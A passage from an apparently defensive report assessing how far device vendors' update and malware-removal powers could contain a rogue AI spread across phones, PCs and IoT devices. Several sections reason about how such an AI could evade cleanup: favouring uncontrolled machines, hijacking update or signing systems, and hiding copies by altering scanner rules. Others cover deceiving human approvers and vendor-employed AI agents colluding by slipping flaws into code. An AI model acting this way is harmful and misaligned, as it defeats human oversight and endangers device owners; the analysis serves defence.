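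Apple's own figures cover the iPhones that used the App Store on a particular day, while Google's cover the devices that contacted the Play Store during a seven-day period. The table below takes Apple's figures from MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Are Running iOS 26* (2026) and iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall [Chart]* (2026). Google's figures come from Schoon's *Android 16 is on 7.5% of devices in latest distribution numbers update* and Sharma's *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (2026).

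| Version | Days since release | Share of devices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 27 | about 50 | 36.4% | Vaculík |
| iOS 27 | 80 | 60.7% | Vaculík |
| iOS 26 | 150 | 66% (74% of iPhones introduced in the last four years) | MacRumors |
| iOS 26 | 265 | 79% (86% of iPhones introduced in the last four years) | iClarified |
| Android 17 | about 125 | 1% | Sharma |
| Android 16 | 174 | 7.5% | Schoon |
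| Android 16 | 496 | 25.4% | Sharma |

Android is slower mainly because most phones get a new version only when their manufacturer releases it. Google's Pixel phones got Android 17 in mid-June 2026 (Kurfürst, 2026, *Android 17 běží jen na 1 % mobilů*), but Pixels are a small part of the market. In 2025, Samsung released its first Android 16 update in September, about three months after Google published that version.

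iOS 27 took about seven weeks to reach 36.4 percent of iPhones, then gained another 24.3 percentage points in about a month. The faster growth may be because Apple usually starts installing updates automatically some weeks after release.

*Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (Prakash, Xie and Huang, 2022) reports that researchers often model updating with an exponential curve or its day-by-day equivalent, in which the same fraction of the remaining devices updates in each period. If half of the remaining devices update every 30 days, a quarter still need the update after 60 days, about 6 percent after 120, and almost none after a year.

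Real iPhones don't follow this model to the end. On June 7, 2026, 11 percent of the iPhones introduced in the previous four years were still on iOS 18 and another 3 percent had something older, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 adoption grows, but still lags slightly behind iOS 18* (2026). All of those phones could run iOS 26, which had been available for almost nine months. A better model would include owners who never update, or at least not until they buy a new phone.

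Outside companies' estimates of version shares can differ widely. In January 2026, StatCounter, which bases its estimates on website visits, put iOS 26 at roughly 15 percent of iPhones, while TelemetryDeck put it at around 60 percent. 9to5Mac noted that figures from app developers were closer to TelemetryDeck's. StatCounter's figure was probably too low because Apple's Safari browser had stopped reporting the iOS version to websites.

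StatCounter's Windows figures need similar caution. Windows Central's *Windows 11 market share jumped double-digits two months in a row* (2026) reports that they show Windows 11 rising from 50.73 percent of Windows use in December 2025 to 72.78 percent in February 2026. On 1.6 billion PCs, that would mean about 350 million upgrades in two months. It's more likely that the sample of web traffic changed. The longer trend is believable, though. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) put Windows 11 on more than 70 percent of Windows PCs in October, five years after its release.

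Microsoft doesn't regularly publish how many PCs have installed each monthly update. Its rules for Home PCs suggest that most connected machines should have an update within days, and nearly all within five weeks, the longest that owners could originally pause updates. PCs that are switched off or short of disk space take longer.

### Old Windows PCs and Android phones

Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reports that 16.9 percent of Windows PCs still ran it in July 2026. The figure came from Lansweeper, which helps organizations keep track of their computers (TechSpot, *One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10*, 2026). Home PCs may well be further behind.

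StatCounter's estimate of Windows 10's share is higher. WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026) reported a new record for Windows 11 in October. That record should be above February's 72.78 percent, which would leave at most about 27 percent for Windows 10. Applied to 1.6 billion devices, the two estimates give between about 270 million and 435 million Windows 10 PCs.

Microsoft can still reach many of these PCs. Owners who enroll in its extended support program still get security fixes, and in June 2026 Microsoft extended that support to 2027. *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that 68 percent of Windows Central readers who answered a poll said they would stay on Windows 10 through 2027. Microsoft has also promised to keep sending malware rules to Defender on Windows 10 until at least October 2028. So on a PC that isn't enrolled, Microsoft could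 still delete a program it recognized as malware, but it couldn't fix the security flaw that let the program in.

Hale reports that the average Windows 10 device has around three times as many active vulnerabilities as a Windows 11 device. A rogue AI that spread by exploiting known flaws would therefore end up disproportionately on old machines, which vendors have the most trouble fixing.

Android has more old devices than Windows. In February, Jungco (2026) reported in *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* that more than 40 percent of Android devices no longer received critical security updates. This matches Google's figures for December 2025, when 42.1 percent of devices ran Android 12 or older. By October 2026, the share running those versions had fallen to 31.8 percent, or about 950 million of Google's 3 billion devices.

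The number of devices without fixes from Google may be higher. Google has usually supported a version of Android for about three and a half years, and Android 13 came out in August 2022. If Google has stopped fixing Android 13 too, the share is 43.6 percent, or about 1.3 billion devices. Some manufacturers write fixes for their older phones themselves, so some of these devices are still protected.

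Google still has a lot of control over old phones because Play services and Play Protect work on versions of Android that it stopped fixing years ago. The new developer verification rule also covers versions as old as Android 7. Google could block or delete an app on most of the 1.3 billion devices within days, but it would need the manufacturer's help to change the kernel on any of them.

### Phones in China, Linux computers and owners who refuse

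Google's device statistics cover only devices that use Google Play, so they leave out most Android phones in China, which come without Google's services. China had about 1.1 billion mobile internet users in 2025, most of whom didn't have an iPhone. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and other manufacturers run their own app stores, scanners and update servers for these phones. Huawei's newest phones run HarmonyOS, which Huawei controls, instead of Android. The manufacturers, rather than Google, can send commands to nearly all of these phones.

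Linux has no single vendor. Anyone can build and distribute a version from the source code, and the computer's owner decides which distributor to trust. Ubuntu, a popular version, installs security fixes automatically by default, but an owner can turn that off with one command. StatCounter's figures for June 2026 gave Linux 4.39 percent of desktop use and Windows 56.55 percent, according to Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026). If the two groups browse the web about equally, 1.6 billion Windows devices would imply roughly 124 million Linux desktops. This estimate is crude, but a better one is hard to find because many Linux distributors don't count their users.

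It is also hard to say how many owners have deliberately switched updates off. If recent iPhones are typical, the 14 percent of them that hadn't moved to iOS 26 after 265 days give a rough upper limit for iPhones. But some of those owners were installing fixes for iOS 18 and objected only to the new version.

### Smart-home devices

Televisions, cameras, speakers and thermostats also connect to the internet, and most get their software from companies much smaller than Apple, Google or Microsoft. Few have enough memory to run a useful AI model, but they could relay an AI's messages or give it a way into a home network. They also give some idea of what happens when the company responsible for updates has little money or interest.

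Prakash and colleagues studied network traffic that volunteers had recorded in 4,562 homes between April 2019 and October 2021. Programs often state their name and version when they request a web page, so the researchers could infer which versions of four common software components the devices were using. None of the smart-home devices had the latest available version of any of the four. One group of Samsung SmartThings devices used the same version of curl, a tool for transferring files, for more than 20 months.

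Computers were also behind, but generally less so. Half of all the devices that used curl were at least 14 versions behind, or about 14 months, and three were more than 90 versions behind, or about 12 years. The researchers couldn't tell whether manufacturers had failed to provide updates or owners had failed to install them. They also had to trust the version numbers that the devices reported, and their sample included only 359 smart-home devices.

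*Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices* (Bradley and Barrera, 2022) analyzed laboratory recordings of 55 IoT devices and found nine that exchanged information about updates without encryption. Their update designs varied. An Amcrest camera, a D-Link movement sensor and a Wemo plug fetched the addresses of new firmware over unencrypted connections, and the researchers found no digital signature or checksum in the firmware. Someone who controlled the connection could have substituted a different file. An Apple TV also downloaded its software without encryption, but it checked signatures and so would have rejected a substituted file.

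Owners often don't know when support ends. Consumer Reports' *Hey Siri, Are You a Zombie?* describes a December 2024 survey of 2,130 Americans. Forty-three percent of those with a connected device said they weren't aware, when they last bought one, that it might lose software support. The US Federal Trade Commission looked at 184 products and found a stated support period for only 11 percent. In December 2023, the US government disrupted a botnet that Chinese state hackers had built from home and small-business routers and cameras that no longer got updates.

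### The BADBOX 2.0 botnet

Off-brand TV boxes are a worse case because some arrive already infected. Google publishes Android's source code, so a factory can put it on a cheap box without Google's approval, leaving out Play Protect and Google's other services. In March 2025, the security company HUMAN described BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of TV boxes, tablets, projectors and other devices of this kind. Some came with a backdoor installed, and others picked it up during setup or from unofficial app stores.

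HUMAN counted more than a million infected devices. When Google sued the botnet's unnamed operators in a New York court in July 2025, it put the number above 10 million. The operators made money by faking clicks on advertisements and by selling access to the owners' home internet connections, which let other criminals hide their locations.

The operators of the BADBOX botnet could install new code on 10 million Android devices, and Google had no way to remove that code. Google closed the advertising accounts involved and updated Play Protect to block apps associated with BADBOX. That protected certified phones, but the infected boxes didn't have Play Protect. Researchers also took over some of the internet addresses that the boxes contacted for instructions. The FBI advised people to look for suspicious devices and consider disconnecting them.

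These boxes typically have 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so they could run only very small models. They would probably be more useful to a rogue AI for hiding its traffic.

### Multiplying the shares

To estimate how many infected devices a vendor could clean, one can multiply four shares:

coverage = share under the vendor × share online × share accepting updates × share correctly detected

Each share has to apply to the devices that remain after the previous step. For example, the second is the share of the vendor's own devices that are online. Multiplying shares measured across all devices gives the right result only if the problems are unrelated. They probably are related, since an old laptop that someone uses twice a year is likely to be both offline and out of date.

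Suppose a rogue AI is on a million computers, and one vendor's software runs on 90 percent of them. Of these, 95 percent go online during the week of the cleanup. The vendor's changes get through on 85 percent of those, and where they do, the detection rule identifies the AI 95 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but none is unusually pessimistic.

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.690

The vendor would reach and correctly identify the AI on about 690,000 of the million computers and miss about 310,000. Improving the detection rule can't help much, because the other three shares would limit coverage to about 727,000 even if the rule never missed. For the vendor to miss fewer than 1,000 computers, the four shares would have to average about 99.975 percent.

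The shares also depend on how long the vendor can wait. If the cleanup required iOS 27, the third share would have been about 36 percent in early November 2026 and 61 percent in early December. A malware rule reaches most connected devices much sooner, so vendors would try that first and then fix the vulnerabilities with system updates.

A rogue AI might also avoid computers that the vendor controls. The example assumes that the AI chooses computers at random, which leaves 10 percent of the infected computers outside the vendor's control. If the AI were three times as likely to choose a given computer outside the vendor's control, that share would rise to 25 percent. The share within the vendor's control would fall from 90 to 75 percent, and the vendor would miss about 425,000 computers. Figures for the general population therefore probably overstate the share of infected computers a vendor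 can reach when an opponent can choose where to run.

### Counting computing power instead of devices

A gaming PC can be much more useful to an AI than a phone. With a 4-gigabyte model, a phone that reads its memory at 60 gigabytes per second is limited to 15 tokens per second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card from 2025, reads 1,792 gigabytes per second, which limits it to 448 tokens per second, about as many as 30 such phones combined.

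Memory size matters even more for larger models. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, enough for a model with about 50 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A good recent phone has 8 to 16 gigabytes and needs some of that for the operating system and other apps. In Apple's recent Macs, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory. Apple sold a version of its 2025 Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, which could hold a model with several hundred billion parameters.

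Suppose an AI runs on 900 phones that each read 60 gigabytes per second and 100 gaming PCs that each read 900. The phones add up to 54,000 gigabytes per second and the PCs to 90,000, so the PCs provide 62.5 percent of the total speed, though they are only a tenth of the devices. Suppose also that vendors can stop the AI on 95 percent of the phones but only 60 percent of the PCs. They would stop it on 91.5 percent of the devices, but this would remove only about 73 percent of its speed. The AI would still have 45 phones and 40 PCs, and the PCs would provide about 93 percent of the remaining speed.

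Weighting phones by computing power probably increases the share that vendors can reach. The most powerful phones are mostly recent, and recent phones are more likely to have current software. For instance, iOS 26 was more common on recent iPhones than on iPhones overall, and Schoon noted that Android 16 spread first among more expensive models. An eight-year-old phone that Google can't patch usually can't run more than a small AI model.

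PCs are different because people upgrade them piece by piece. Someone can put a new graphics card into a 2016 computer that doesn't meet Microsoft's requirements for Windows 11. *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam* (Hales, 2026) reports that Windows 11 was on more than 70 percent of the PCs in the June 2026 survey by Steam, the largest store for PC games. Most of the rest ran Windows 10 or Linux. StatCounter gives Windows 11 about the same share of Windows PCs in general, so gaming PCs don't seem to be much more up to date than others.

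Steam's survey doesn't cover people who build computers specifically to run AI models. These machines may have two or more graphics cards, and many run Linux because most AI software works well on it. Nobody seems to know how many there are. If they are as common among powerful machines as they appear to be from their owners' online forums, Linux runs on much more than 4 percent of the home computing power that an AI could use.

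Macs with a lot of memory are a better target for a vendor. Apple designs the processor, writes the operating system and supplies the graphics driver, so it could in principle change how all three handle large models. But software that Apple hasn't approved is easier to run on a Mac than on an iPhone, and Mac owners can refuse system updates. 9to5Mac pointed out in February that Apple doesn't share adoption figures for macOS as it does for iOS, so outsiders can't say how quickly such a change would spread.

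### Graphics drivers

Nvidia sells the large majority of separate graphics cards, so it supplies the graphics driver on most gaming PCs. It might therefore be able to limit AI on machines that Microsoft struggles to control, and it has already tried something similar.

In February 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers had trouble finding them. Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect mining of Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, and run it at about half speed, while games would run normally. The driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another so that miners couldn't remove the limit by changing the driver alone.

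Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit in some setups. It withdrew the driver, but miners had already saved copies. Nvidia then sold revised cards that wouldn't work with the older drivers. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that got full mining speed from most of the restricted cards.

An AI limit would be harder to build. Ethereum mining was one fixed calculation that read memory in an unusual pattern. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and so do programs that sharpen images in games, remove noise from video calls or analyze medical scans. Nvidia could slow down all such work on home cards, but its customers bought many of those cards partly for this work. It might do better to look for something more specific, such as a program that keeps one very large set of parameters in memory for days, but a rogue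 AI could respond by splitting the model up or restarting it every hour.

Graphics cards that people already own are also a problem, because Nvidia doesn't force driver updates and old drivers keep working for years. Gamers install new drivers because new games run better with them, but a rogue AI would have a strong reason to keep the old one.

Microsoft and Nvidia could together force a driver change that neither could easily force alone. If Nvidia released a driver that limited its graphics cards, Microsoft could deliver it through Windows Update and add the older versions to its list of blocked drivers. After the next restart, a PC that had received the list would have to use the new driver or do without the card's full power. The two companies would need to be very sure that the new driver worked.

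This plan would fail on Linux, where Microsoft has no blocklist. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, publishes the source code of its Linux driver, so anyone could remove a limit from it. Nvidia has published part of its Linux driver's source code since 2022, but its recent cards also run firmware that Nvidia must sign. A limit in that firmware would be much harder to remove. Nvidia could build one into new cards, but most existing cards would probably keep accepting the older signed firmware that their owners already have.

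## Faulty updates and captured update systems

If Microsoft tried to stop an AI by forcing a graphics driver update onto hundreds of millions of PCs, a faulty driver could do more damage than the AI. An attacker who took over the update channel could do the same damage on purpose. These dangers need different defenses, because a company can catch most of its own mistakes by trying an update on a few machines first, but an attacker can write an update that works normally on those machines.

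### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, mainly to companies and other large organizations. Falcon includes a driver in the Windows kernel, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it files of new detection rules. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed Windows PCs around the world. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft hadn't sent the file and had no part in the error.

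CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new type of rule that had 21 fields, when Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted anything in the last field, so the driver never tried to read a 21st value. One of the rules sent on July 19 required a specific value in that field, so the driver read past the end of the list into memory it shouldn't have accessed, and Windows crashed. An error like this in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but in the kernel it stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the rule because it was also written to expect 21 values.

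The file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent rule files to everyone at once so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. It classed them as configuration data, not code. Microsoft's certification tests had covered the driver only with the rule files that existed at the time of testing.

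Withdrawing the file didn't repair the PCs that already had it. Falcon's driver loads early in startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs, so on an affected PC it read the bad file and crashed Windows again. Some PCs downloaded the corrected file between crashes, but CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* acknowledged that others might not stay online long enough. Somebody had to start those PCs in safe mode, which loads only essential drivers, and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* described. Many companies had encrypted their disks, so their staff also had to type a 48-digit recovery key into each PC. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million PCs would have taken more than 2.1 million hours.

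Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published repair scripts. By the evening of July 29, the number of Windows machines connecting to CrowdStrike was back to about 99 percent of its level before the failure. So the repair took about ten days, even though most of the machines belonged to organizations with technical staff. A similar failure on home PCs would probably take much longer to repair.

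A vendor trying to stop a rogue AI would probably start with a new malware rule, which could fail in the same way. A bad Microsoft Defender rule that crashed 1 percent of the 1.6 billion active Windows devices would disable 16 million, nearly twice as many as CrowdStrike did. Staged rollout would reduce the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 PCs and probably stopped there. CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. But releasing a rule against a rogue AI in stages would also give the AI more time to spread.

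### What Microsoft changed afterwards

Microsoft's main response was a platform that lets security companies do more of their work outside the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private trial for some of them, and the company released the finished platform for Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. A security product that uses the platform can run as an ordinary program. It receives notifications from Windows about events such as a new program starting, and can have Windows block them. If the product causes trouble during startup, Windows has ways to recover.

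Security companies are only beginning to use the platform. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first products for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned to add support in early 2027. Microsoft's Defender was also due to use the platform in early 2027, but only in a preview. A CrowdStrike executive described the platform as a way to "augment" protection in the kernel, so Falcon will apparently keep its driver for now. A faulty driver could therefore still crash Windows more than two years after the failure.

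Microsoft also added quick machine recovery, which lets a PC that repeatedly fails to start open a small recovery system, go online and download a fix from Windows Update. This could have avoided a lot of the manual work in July 2024. However, the feature is off by default on the Pro and Enterprise editions, which most of CrowdStrike's customers use. It also wouldn't help a PC whose firmware had blocked the Windows boot manager, because the recovery system normally starts through the same boot manager.

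Microsoft now requires its security partners to test their updates more rigorously, release them gradually and have a plan for responding to failures.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures at large organizations in November 2026 raised the question of whether hurried security patching was breaking important systems. The companies' explanations only partly support that idea. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11, partly because of a defect in a network fix the company had been installing since the summer, according to Microsoft. It said that AI hadn't caused the outage but didn't say what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments on November 16, and Apple blamed an internal update for disruptions to the App Store and Apple Music the next day. As reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips,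 Chan and Huamani, 2026), these explanations don't mention security holes found by AI.

The link to patching is clearer at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, which lost an internal network for classified messages on November 17. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organizations were rushing to fix them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, hadn't come back up properly after patching. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the network appeared to be working again by November 20.

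Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also attributed recent banking glitches to urgent AI-related security patching. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relayed a *Washington Sun* report that sources at banks and the NSA had told Congress much the same. That headline goes too far for the outages as a whole, because Secretary of State Marco Rubio said each failure had a different cause. The government and the companies also said they had no evidence of a cyberattack.

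Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said patching could cause such failures because AI finds flaws in many systems very quickly, and organizations then feel they have to fix them immediately and often all at once. A vendor responding to a rogue AI would be under even more pressure.

The November outages mostly involved organizations' own servers rather than their customers' devices. But vendors' powers over devices also depend on servers, as became clear in 2020 when Apple's checking server slowed down. If a hurried patch took down Microsoft's update servers during an outbreak, Microsoft couldn't send out new rules until it repaired the servers.

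### Two attacks through update systems

Attackers have used software updates to install spyware. In May 2012, the Russian security company Kaspersky and research teams in Iran and Hungary disclosed Flame, spyware that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Kaspersky estimated about 1,000 victims. The *Washington Post* later reported that the United States and Israel had developed it.

Once Flame had infected one PC, that PC could pose as a Windows Update server to others on the same network and offer them a program that seemed to carry Microsoft's signature. Flame's makers had forged the certificate behind that signature. They exploited an outdated hash function in a Microsoft licensing system, whose certificates Windows wrongly accepted for signing software. They didn't need Microsoft's private keys or access to its real update servers.

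Microsoft revoked the certificates involved on June 3, 2012. It then changed Windows Update to accept only signatures made under certificates reserved for updates, so that a mistake in an unrelated Microsoft product couldn't let attackers forge updates again.

The attack on the computer maker ASUS went further, because the malware came from the company's real servers. Between June and November 2018, they distributed altered copies of Live Update, a program that came with ASUS PCs and installed new drivers and firmware. The copies carried genuine ASUS signatures. Kaspersky disclosed the attack in March 2019. About 57,000 of its customers had installed an altered copy, and it estimated that more than a million people had done so in total.

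The attackers were targeting only about 600 specific PCs, and the altered program did nothing further on the others. If ASUS had tested it on 1,000 PCs chosen at random from a million, the test would on average have included fewer than one target. A staged rollout could easily have finished without anyone noticing a problem. ASUS eventually released a clean version with stronger checks and a tool owners could use to find out whether the attack had affected their PCs.

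Microsoft has also lost control of a key used to sign logins rather than software. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used it to forge logins and read email at 22 organizations, including the US State Department. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

### What an AI could do with a vendor's update system

A rogue AI that took over a vendor's update system would control the main tool for stopping the AI. Its power would depend on which parts of the system it held. With a stolen signing key, it could make software that devices would accept, but it would still have to deliver that software, as the Flame malware did by posing as an update server. For iPhones, it would also need authorization from Apple's server.

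A build server, which turns source code into finished software, would be more useful to the AI. If the AI changed the software there, the vendor would sign and deliver the changes itself. In 2020, investigators found that hackers had done this to SolarWinds, which makes network management software. About 18,000 customers had downloaded the altered version.

An AI with control over a vendor's malware rules might be able to hide copies of itself without sending out any software of its own, by making the scanner ignore them. The vendor would see only that its cleanup had missed some machines. Vendors already expect to miss many, so they might not suspect sabotage.

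An attacker who captured an update system could also send an update that makes devices reject the vendor's later repairs. An iPhone's owner could still restore the phone from a clean computer. But if the private key matching the Boot ROM's public key leaked, Apple couldn't replace that public key in phones it had already sold. Microsoft can replace its startup certificates, but only slowly.

Sending fewer updates would give an attacker fewer opportunities to tamper with detection software. But a vendor fighting an AI that kept changing its files and behavior would need to update its detection rules constantly, or they would soon be out of date.

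### Protecting the keys and the people who approve updates

Companies usually keep important signing keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that create a key and never release it. A server sends the module a digest, and the module returns a signature. Since June 2023, industry rules have required developers who buy code-signing certificates from public certificate authorities to protect their keys in hardware.

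A hardware security module makes a signing key hard to steal but doesn't prevent its misuse. An AI that controlled a server authorized to request signatures could send the module a digest of its own software and get a valid signature back. The AI would lose that ability when the vendor shut it out of the server, whereas it could use a stolen key until devices stopped accepting that key.

A company can make misuse harder by setting a module to sign only after several people approve. Suppose Microsoft requires three engineers to approve a driver update, and an AI has a 10 percent chance of deceiving each of them. If they check the update independently, the chance of deceiving all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But if they all rely on the same AI-written summary of the changes, the chance might be closer to 1 in 10, because one misleading summary could fool all three.

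Human approval is also impractical for many of the vendors' signatures. Apple's server signs a separate reply for every iPhone that installs an update, so people can approve the list of permitted versions but not each reply. Microsoft has little time to have several people review emergency Defender rules. The fastest powers probably get the least human checking, but vendors publish too little about their internal procedures for outsiders to know how much.

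An AI would then have to get its update through a staged rollout. It could make the update harmless until a certain date or until a separate command arrived, much as the MySupport spyware waited for a code, and by then most devices might have the update. Staged rollout works best against mistakes because they aren't designed to stay hidden until the rollout is finished.

#### AI that works for the vendor

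An AI that already works for a vendor could have some of this access without breaking in. Satya Nadella said in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's repositories, and the share has probably grown since. Companies also use AI agents to review code, investigate crashes and run servers. An agent that wanted to help a rogue AI could hide a flaw in an ordinary change for the vendor to sign as usual.

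Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain XZ Utils, a file compression tool that most versions of Linux include, and added a backdoor in early 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few ordinary users. An AI agent could work on a project for just as long, and it might contribute to hundreds of projects at once.

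The volume of patches makes such a change easier to miss. Microsoft's engineers can't examine each fix as closely as they could when there were a hundred a month. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at writing patches as at exploiting flaws. If so, vendors that rely on AI to keep up will also ship more honest mistakes.

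AI reviewers can help, since they have already found many flaws in Apple's software. Copies of the model that wrote the code are less reassuring as reviewers, because they may share its blind spots or its aims. A vendor could use a different company's model for review and require a person to approve anything that affects signing or updates. It could also deny every AI agent access to the signing modules, though this would slow the emergency responses that a fast-moving AI might make necessary.

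### Public logs of signed software

Even a vendor with good internal controls could sign an update it didn't intend to. A public log makes this easier to discover. The vendor adds the digest of every update to a list that anyone can read, and devices refuse updates that aren't on it. Web browsers already use logs like this for website certificates.

A phone has to be able to check one entry without downloading the whole log. Suppose the log contains four updates with digests A, B, C and D. The log hashes A and B together to get AB, hashes C and D to get CD, and then hashes AB and CD to get the root, which is unrelated to root certificates. To prove that the third update is in the log, the server sends the phone D and AB. The phone computes C from the update, hashes it with D to get CD, and then hashes AB with CD. If the result matches the published root, the update is in the log. For a log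 with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 digests, because each extra digest doubles the number of entries a proof can cover.

A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in the older one, in the same order. If the operator deletes or alters an old entry, anyone who kept the old root can detect the change.

But an operator, or an AI that had taken over its servers, could keep two logs and show most phones a clean one while showing a few targeted phones one that included a malicious update. Each log would look consistent by itself. To prevent this, independent organizations called witnesses can check every new root. A witness confirms that the new log only adds to the one whose root it last approved, then signs the new root, which is called cosigning. A phone accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

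Requiring more signatures makes it harder for an operator to get two conflicting logs accepted. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, the two logs need six signatures in total, so one dishonest witness could be enough if the operator split the honest ones between the logs. If phones require four signatures, the two logs need eight, and at least three witnesses have to sign both. In general, with *n* witnesses and a requirement of *k* signatures, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must be dishonest. However, under the four-signature rule, no phone can accept a new update if two of the five witnesses go offline.

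#### What a log can catch

Flame's fake update would have failed this kind of check because Microsoft would never have logged it. The altered ASUS program would either have been missing from the log or have appeared as an entry that nobody at ASUS remembered making. To catch that entry, someone would have had to compare the log with ASUS's own release records, and perhaps nobody would have done so, as with eMudhra's weak certificates.

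A log records which updates a vendor signed but doesn't check whether they are safe. CrowdStrike's faulty file could have been logged correctly and still crashed just as many PCs. SolarWinds would also have logged its tampered software, because the company believed it was releasing its own work. Outsiders can sometimes catch that kind of tampering by building the software from its public source code and comparing the digest of their build with that of the released version. They can't do this for most of Windows or iOS because that source code is secret.

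#### How far the vendors have gone

Google has done the most to log consumer device software publicly. It has kept a public log of system software for its Pixel phones since the Pixel 6 in 2021, and has added one for some of its own Android apps. A Pixel owner with some technical skill can use a computer to check that the phone's software is in the log. The phone doesn't require this proof before installing an update, so the log can help people detect a secret version but doesn't prevent its installation. Google engineers have also developed small computers that volunteers can host as witnesses for public logs.

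Apple has a stricter system for its own servers. Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and the phone sends them only to servers whose software is recorded in Apple's public log. Apple doesn't appear to have a similar log for iOS.

In November 2025, Microsoft introduced a preview of a log called Signing Transparency, intended mainly for software in its cloud. It doesn't appear to cover ordinary Windows updates.

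Apple, Google and Microsoft don't seem to keep public logs of their malware rules, although these rules can change within minutes what a billion devices will run. Publishing the rules in full would help malware authors avoid them. A vendor could instead publish only the rules' digests, which would let it prove later which rules each device had received. But outsiders still couldn't tell whether someone had secretly configured the scanner to ignore an AI.

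## Who can make the vendors act, and who can stop them

Microsoft can send a new malware rule to home PCs without asking the owners, because they agreed to automatic updates when they accepted the Windows license. It is much less clear who can order Microsoft to send one. Governments have tried several times to control what vendors do with people's devices, mostly under laws written for other purposes, and courts have settled few of the disputes.

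### What owners agree to

Under the Windows license (Microsoft, 2024), users accept updates "without any additional notice" and agree not to claim damages for things like lost work. Where local law allows such claims anyway, the license caps them at what the user paid for Windows, or at $50 if it was free.

Google's store terms are more explicit about deletion. Google (2024) reserved the right to remove apps known to harm devices, data or users, including apps from outside its store. It could also update an app regardless of the owner's settings to fix a critical flaw or "prevent abuse". Google replaced these terms in July 2026, but Android Authority (2026) described most of the revisions as clarifications, so Google probably still has these powers.

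Apple's *visionOS Software License Agreement*, which covers the Vision Pro headset, lets owners turn off automatic operating system updates. Even then, Apple may install some system files for "legal, regulatory, public safety, or technical considerations". It may also remove or disable its own software and services without notice. Apple's iPhone licenses have long contained similar terms. Console vendors claim even more control. Microsoft's services agreement (2025) lets the company change an Xbox so that it no longer runs unauthorized games or works with unauthorized accessories.

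Vendors need this permission because deleting a program from someone else's computer without authorization is a crime in many countries. The owner of an infected PC has an agreement with Microsoft, and that consent is probably enough for Microsoft to delete a rogue AI from the PC, even though the AI has no agreement with Microsoft.

Vendors don't have to disclose much about how they use these powers. Google tells owners "in most cases" when Play Protect has deleted an app. The EU's Digital Services Act requires app stores to give developers a reason for removing their apps, but that duty probably doesn't cover a malware scanner that deletes a program someone got elsewhere.

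A software company can sue a vendor for blocking its product, though US law protects vendors that do so in good faith. In 2009, a federal appeals court ruled against Zango, an adware company that had sued Kaspersky for blocking its programs. Ten years later, the same court held that the protection doesn't cover blocking a competitor to win business. Apple would therefore probably face little legal risk if it blocked a program that a rogue AI was using. The program's developer would have a better case if Apple sold a competing product.

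### Apple and the FBI in 2016

In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The FBI didn't know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The judge told Apple to make and sign a version of iOS that removed this limit and let a computer enter the guesses. At 80 milliseconds per guess, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in just over 13 minutes.

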